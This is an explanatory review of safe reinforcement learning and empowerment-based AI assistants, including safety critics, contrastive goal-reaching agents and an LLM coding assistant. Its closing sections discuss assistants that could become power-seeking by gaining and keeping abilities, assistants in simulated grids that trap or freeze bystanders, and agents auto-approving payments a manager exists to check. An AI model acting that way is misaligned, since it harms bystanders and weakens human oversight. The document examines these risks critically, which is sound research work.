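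All the mistakes on the cart happened after the safety policy had taken control. In a typical case, the members of the critic ensemble disagreed sharply just beforehand, which suggests that the safety policy had received little training in those states. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues propose using such disagreement as a signal to switch to the safety policy earlier.

As for the last assumption, *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) describes a car that has not yet hit a pedestrian but is already too close and going too fast to stop. The paper calls such a state *irrecoverable*. SQRL would choose the least risky action there, and the car would still hit the pedestrian.

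Their own method learns a model of how the world responds to actions and uses it to predict ten steps ahead. In these predictions, every step after a failure carries a penalty C. They calculated how large C must be for any safe action to score higher than any unsafe one. With rewards between 0 and 1, a discount of 0.99 and failure at most ten steps away, 0.11 is enough. This assumes predictable dynamics and an accurate model. In four simulated running tasks, the method earned similar or better rewards than SQRL with a fraction of the failures. Unlike SQRL, it needs a rule that can recognise failure in predicted states.

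### Handing over control

Srinivasan and Chelsea Finn, who co-wrote the SQRL paper, also co-wrote *Recovery RL*, without Eysenbach. It uses the safety critic differently from SQRL. Its task policy is trained only to maximise reward. When the critic rates a proposed action as too risky, a second policy, trained to minimise the predicted risk, acts instead. This resembles the early abort in *Leave No Trace*, except that the second policy only has to reach somewhere safe nearby.

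Thananjeyan and colleagues gave SQRL and the other critic-based methods the same recorded failures to learn from, so the comparison mostly tests how each method uses its critic. In six simulated tasks, *Recovery RL* had between 2 and 20 times as many successes per failure as the next-best method. On a physical surgical robot, which had to avoid obstacles using camera images, the ratio was three times as high, although SQRL was not included in that test. In most of the simulated tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a failure happened. Thananjeyan and colleagues found this encouraging, since a robot that predicts a failure could at least call a person. Shaik and Venkataraman later saw the same pattern with their sliding cube.

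*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest recent result on hardware. Its algorithm, SOOPER, starts with a cautious policy already prepared from a simulator or old data. Before each action, SOOPER adds the safety cost so far in the episode to a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if the agent takes that action and then follows the cautious policy. If the total reaches a fixed budget, the cautious policy takes over. Small costs therefore add up over an episode, unlike in SQRL, whose mask starts afresh at every step.

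The pessimism comes from an ensemble of learned models, and the estimated cost rises where they disagree. Wendl and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the agent stays within its budget throughout learning. Their proof no longer needs an exact critic, but it needs reliable estimates of the models' uncertainty, known limits on how abruptly the world can change and, above all, a safe policy to fall back on. In five training runs, a remote-controlled race car learned to get past three tyres and ended with roughly twice the reward of the cautious policy, without exceeding its budget.

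Other work from 2026 changes how an agent responds to a warning of danger, or how much weight it gives the warning. Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, predict whether a four-legged robot will stay upright over the next stretch of time, and adjust a risky action as little as possible instead of discarding it. This reduced falls in simulation when they pushed the robot or changed the terrain. *SHAPO* (2026) updates the policy more cautiously where estimates are unreliable. In its tests, this caution mattered more in the policy than in the critic.

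In *Arrive and Survive*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) added a learned risk estimate to the goal-reaching algorithms that Eysenbach developed after SQRL. They found that these algorithms give too much credit to an action that reaches the goal and then ends in a fall. To correct this, they train a small network to estimate Z, the chance that the agent is still going at a randomly chosen future moment, where nearer moments are more likely to be chosen. Apart from one factor of the discount, 1 − Z is the same quantity that SQRL's critic estimates, and learning it requires only the same failure label.

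Li and colleagues add log Z to an action's score, which makes the agent less likely to choose a risky action but doesn't rule it out. A simulated humanoid's average time at its goal rose from 22 to 266 steps out of 1,000. Survival improved in all 12 tasks, though in five of them the robot reached its goal in fewer episodes. The method has no separate practice phase, so the humanoid still has to fall during the task to learn about falling.

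## How do his later agents learn without rewards, and what does that mean for the people they assist?

His later agents use their own stored experience to estimate which states each action tends to lead to, and then choose the action most likely to lead to the goal. Nobody writes a reward formula or labels failures. The same kind of estimate can measure how much a person's actions affect what happens next. Eysenbach and his co-authors have used such estimates to train assistants that try to increase a person's influence.

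### Telling real futures from random ones

*Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method, called *contrastive reinforcement learning*. It uses two neural networks. One turns the current state and an action into a list of numbers, or *representation*, φ(s, a). The other turns a possible future state g into a representation of the same length, ψ(g). The score for the pair is the *inner product* of the two representations, which is calculated by multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding up the results.

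To train the networks, the program takes a step from the stored experience, say a gentle push of the puck, and pairs it with a state that came later in the same attempt. It picks this later state at random, favouring those that came soon after the push. It also pairs the push with a state from an unrelated moment. The networks learn to give the first kind of pair a high score and the second kind a low one.

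Suppose the puck is on the mark in 6% of the states that follow a gentle push, but in only 2% of all stored states. That outcome is three times as common in real pairs as in random ones, and the best possible score is the logarithm of this ratio, log 3, or about 1.1. In general, the best score is

φ(s, a) · ψ(g) = log [ p(g | s, a) / p(g) ]

where p(g | s, a) is the chance of finding the agent in state g at a randomly chosen later moment, and p(g) is how common g is overall. When the agent compares two actions for the same goal, p(g) cancels out. An action that scores 1.3 higher therefore has e^1.3, or about 3.7, times the chance of leading to the goal. If a hard shove scores −0.2 in this example, its chance is about 1.6%, against 6% for the gentle push.

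Eysenbach and his co-authors proved that p(g | s, a) is a Q-function. Its reward, which nobody has to write down, is 1 − γ times the probability of being at the goal on the next step. A safety critic estimates something very similar, with a failure in place of the goal.

The stored experience comes from attempts at many different goals, so the score only estimates where the agent's past behaviour would lead on average, not where the agent would end up if it were trying to reach g. The proof that the method improves the policy requires an extra step that discards misleading examples. The main experiments left this step out because it sometimes made performance worse.

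The method still worked well. In one simulated task, a robot arm had to move an object from one bin to another using only camera images. The method succeeded less than half the time, but none of the others Eysenbach and colleagues compared it with made any progress.

### One goal, and much deeper networks

Goal-reaching agents usually practise on a range of goals, from easy to hard. In *A Single Goal is All You Need*, the experiment where a robot played "table tennis" with a block, Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024) gave the agent only a single hard goal. On each of three robot-arm tasks, an agent that acted at random never succeeded in 600,000 attempts. The contrastive agent first succeeded after an average of 3,197 attempts at putting a lid on a box, 9,329 at moving a block between bins and 15,895 at inserting a peg. It also did better than a version that practised on easy, medium and hard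 goals chosen by people.

Liu and colleagues could not explain why this worked. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues, 2025), with Eysenbach as last author, explains much of it. At the start of training, every state has a representation close to that of the goal, so the whole maze looks promising. The agent heads for whatever looks most like the goal. If the goal isn't there, training makes the states along that path look less like the goal, and the agent tries somewhere else. Once it finds the goal, the states along the successful path come to look more like the goal, and the agent keeps using that path.

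The other way to improve these agents has been to enlarge their networks. Networks in reinforcement learning usually have two to five layers, or stages of computation. The prize-winning *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) compared 4 layers with up to 64, using a version of the method that scores a pair by the distance between its representations instead of their inner product. The deeper agents spent 2 to 5 times as long near the goal in robot-arm tasks, over 20 times as long in some long mazes, and over 50 times as long in some tasks with a simulated humanoid. In one humanoid maze, performance kept improving up to 1,024 layers. Depth helped little when the agent learned only from a fixed set of old data, so part of the benefit seems to come from better exploration.

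The humanoid's behaviour also changed with network depth. With 4 layers, it fell over or threw itself at the target. With 16, it walked there upright, and a 256-layer agent learned to vault a wall that blocked its way in a maze.

None of these papers measures safety in the sense that the two early papers did. The 2022 paper reports success rates, and Wang and colleagues measure how long the agent spends near the goal. Liu and colleagues also measure how many places the agent visits and its robustness when somebody moves the object a few centimetres. Nobody counted collisions, falls or broken parts, although early exploration included punching the box lid and pushing the block far away. The impact statement in *1000 Layer Networks* says the work may have many societal consequences, but none that must be highlighted.

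This omission is understandable for work in simulation, but it matters for a real robot. A goal specifies where the robot should end up but not what it should avoid on the way. If the wall had been there to keep the humanoid away from people, the goal alone would have given the humanoid no reason to stay behind it. A safety critic can add that constraint, and so can a separate safety policy like the one Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues trained.

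Bastankhah and colleagues made a small start on the problem in experiments they call preliminary. In a maze with four rooms, they set the representation of every state in one room to the exact opposite of the goal's. The agent avoided that room during and after training and found another way to the goal. Someone still has to know in advance which room is dangerous, which is much the same work as writing a penalty.

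In a companion experiment, the researchers gave a patch of floor the same representation as the goal. The agent was strongly drawn to the patch, and often detoured there even on attempts when it reached the real goal. The agent pursues whatever its networks represent as similar to the goal, so an error in the representation can lead it to pursue the wrong thing.

*Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026) deals with exploration without external rewards, and *Learning Object Manipulation from Scratch via Contrastive Interaction* (2026) deals with handling objects. The survival estimate that Li and colleagues added to these algorithms is more relevant to safety.

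### Rewarding an assistant for a person's influence

An assistant has a harder problem than a robot that is given a goal, because only the person it helps knows the goal. The usual approach is to infer what the person wants from their actions and then help with that. If the inference is wrong, the assistant may pursue the wrong goal. Myers, Ellis, Eysenbach and two colleagues tried to avoid this inference in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024). Their assistant tries to give the person's actions more effect on what happens, whatever the person is trying to do.

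The quantity it increases is *effective empowerment*. Suppose a person stands in front of two doors and uses each half the time. If both doors open, knowing which one the person chose tells you which room they will be in, and the probability of that room rises from 0.5 to 1. If boxes block one door, the person ends up in the same room either way, and knowing the choice tells you nothing. *Mutual information* averages the logarithm of this change in probability:

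I = E [ log ( P(future state | state, person's action) / P(future state | state) ) ]

The person's empowerment is log 2, or about 0.69, when both doors are open, and 0 when one is blocked. An assistant that moves the boxes therefore increases the person's empowerment without knowing which room they want. Effective empowerment is the discounted total of this quantity over time. It is "effective" because it depends on how the person actually behaves. Someone who always takes the left door has an effective empowerment of 0 at that point, even if both doors are open.

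The assistant can estimate the person's influence on future states with two contrastive scores. The first measures how likely a future state is given the situation, the assistant's action and the person's action. The second leaves out the person's action. Both scores are relative to how common that future state is overall, so this term cancels when the assistant subtracts the second from the first. The difference reflects only the influence of the person's action, plus a constant that doesn't affect learning. If the scores are 2.0 and 0.7, the difference is 1.3, so the person's action made that future about 3.7 (e^1.3) times as likely. The assistant then uses this difference as its reward in ordinary reinforcement learning.

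But is more influence good for the person? Myers and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions,

√(effective empowerment) ≤ (β / e) × (the person's average reward)

where e is about 2.72, and β is higher for a person who more consistently chooses the best action. Empowerment therefore puts a floor under how well the person does. The theorem assumes that:

- the person's possible rewards are uniformly distributed, so no kind of goal is favoured in advance;
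- the person and the assistant can eventually reach every state;
- the person is *Boltzmann-rational*, which means that they choose better actions exponentially more often;
- the discount is close to 1, so the distant future counts for nearly as much as the present.

The uniform distribution seems the least realistic of these, because people want a few outcomes very much and have no interest in most others. The floor is also an average over all the goals the person might have had, so it doesn't guarantee anything for someone with one particular goal.

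The main test was Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The person was a simulated player that imitated human play. Scores are rewards, so higher is better:

| Kitchen | Empowerment | Inferring the reward | Older empowerment method | Random assistant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.00 | 60.33 | 36.71 | 59.36 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.40 | 5.96 | 5.69 | 6.02 |
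| Cramped Room | 91.33 | 39.24 | 5.13 | 69.26 |

The new method scored highest in every kitchen, but the other methods were weak. An assistant that acted at random beat the older method in all three kitchens and beat reward inference in two. The random assistant is therefore the more informative comparison, and the new method scored 21% to 40% higher than it did.

The older method comes from *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020), which estimates empowerment from how widely the final states vary when the program simulates random actions. Du and colleagues tested their method with real people, which Myers and colleagues did not do with their 2024 method. The 2024 method also requires the assistant to see the person's actions, and it learns by trial and error, which could be unpleasant for the person being assisted.

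### A coding assistant that learns when to stop

The next paper, *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025), did include real people. It addresses a common annoyance with programming assistants. The assistant suggests a long block of code, and the programmer accepts it, then has to find and fix the part based on a wrong guess. Their solution is to have the assistant write the predictable code and stop when the programmer has a real choice to make.

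They train the assistant on existing programs. To make each example, they cut a program at a random point and use a language model to estimate the probability of each following *token* (a word or piece of a word). They then keep the longest continuation for which the product of these probabilities stays above a limit. If the token probabilities are 0.98, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60, the running product is 0.98, 0.93, 0.84 and then 0.50. With a limit of 0.80, the example ends after three tokens, and the assistant learns to stop at points like this.

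A person's empowerment at a given point cannot be larger than the unpredictability of what they will write next. Predictable text therefore has low empowerment, and the assistant can write it without reducing the person's influence much. But unpredictable text can have low empowerment too. The wording of a comment, for example, may be hard to predict but have no effect on how the program runs, so the text left for the person to write isn't necessarily important.

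In simulated tests, another language model played the programmer, and the limit was about 0.80. An assistant based on a small Llama model helped the simulated programmer solve 17.6% of 554 problems, compared with 7.0% for the best alternative. The programs used for training also came from a language model, although the method is meant to learn from human writing.

Eighteen people then took part in a double-blind study. Each worked on a Python problem for 25 minutes alone, then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants in random order. One was the trained assistant, and the other was the same model without the training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion.

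| Measure | Empowerment assistant | Alternative |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Would enjoy using more | 78% of participants | 22% |
| Gave more relevant suggestions | 61% of participants | 39% |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion | 43.6 characters | 82.2 characters |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

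The differences in preference (p = 0.015), acceptance and deletion were statistically significant, but the difference in relevance was not (p = 0.240). After a pilot, the researchers set the study's limit at about 0.06, which is much looser than in the simulations. If every token had a probability of 0.90, the limit of 0.80 would allow 2 tokens and the limit of about 0.06 would allow 26.

The result is encouraging, but it is hard to tell how much of it is due to empowerment. Participants may simply have liked an assistant that interrupted less and wrote less. By these averages, each participant accepted roughly 17 suggestions from the empowerment assistant and 21 from the other, so the empowerment assistant's acceptance rate was higher because it made fewer suggestions. The study also didn't report whether people solved more problems or measure whether they had more control over the program.

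### The risks the authors name

Both papers discuss what could go wrong, in joint statements by Eysenbach and his co-authors.

Myers and colleagues think the main risk is that empowerment may conflict with what a person wants. For example, having a child leaves a couple with far fewer options for their holidays, but nobody wants an assistant that hinders them from having a child for that reason. The example also shows the problem with assuming uniformly distributed rewards, since many of the things people value most involve giving up other options.

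They also say that somebody has to choose whom to empower, and that this choice needs care because power has historically been unequally distributed. It would also be trivial to flip the sign in the formula so that the "assistant" reduces a person's influence. They imagine someone using such a tool against political opponents.

Ellis and colleagues add that training an assistant to empower itself "would create a general power-seeking agent". They say their own methods do not pose this risk, because those methods focus on collaboration between people and AI, but they report no experiment that tests this claim.

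The claim is plausible for the coding assistant because it learns to imitate predictable text, nothing in its training rewards its own influence, and the person can reject every suggestion. But the stated reason, a focus on collaboration, is weak because it describes the method's purpose, not what an agent might learn from it. The 2024 assistant learns by reinforcement and receives reward whenever the person's actions matter. If being able to move more objects would let it help more, it has some incentive to gain and keep that ability. This is an inference from the formula, and no experiment has shown it. Measuring the assistant's own empowerment before and after training would be one way to check.

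A more immediate concern is using the stopping rule outside code editing. Ellis and colleagues suggest that future agents could recognise when a person would predictably take an action and take it for them. Suppose a manager approves 99% of payments. A limit of 0.80 would let the agent approve payments automatically, but the manager is there to reject the other 1%, so predictability is a poor guide here to whether a decision matters.

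### What happens to everybody else

The most developed outside criticism concerns people whom the assistant isn't trying to help. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, added a bystander to small simulated grids in which an assistant moves boxes for a user. They say that the assistant disempowers the bystander if the bystander has less effective empowerment than with an assistant that acts at random. By this definition any loss counts, however small. They generated 100 layouts for each of four kinds of assistant and compared two objectives:

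| What the assistant can do | Disempowers bystander: maximising user's empowerment | Disempowers bystander: inferring user's goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In some layouts, the assistant stayed on the bystander's goal. In another, the bystander started out trapped in a corner, and the assistant left the box in place because freeing the bystander did not help the user.

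These results are evidence against empowerment as a complete answer, but stronger evidence against the usual alternative of inferring the person's goal. The differences in the first two rows are not statistically significant, while those in the last two are large. Yang and colleagues suspect that the goal-inferring assistant treats the bystander's movements as noise and freezes the bystander to remove it. The empowerment calculation already models the bystander as moving at random, so the assistant gains less from freezing them.

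They estimated empowerment by simulating three steps ahead instead of using contrastive scores, so this tests the objective but not the 2024 algorithm. The grids are also only five squares by five, and the bystander never adapts to what the assistant does.

As a possible remedy, Yang and colleagues rewarded the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. This increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, and made no significant difference in the rest. The user's reward fell significantly. The assistant would also need to know what actions each bystander can take, and somebody has to decide how much each person's influence should count. Yang and colleagues weighted the two equally, but they say there is no correct answer about whom to prioritise.
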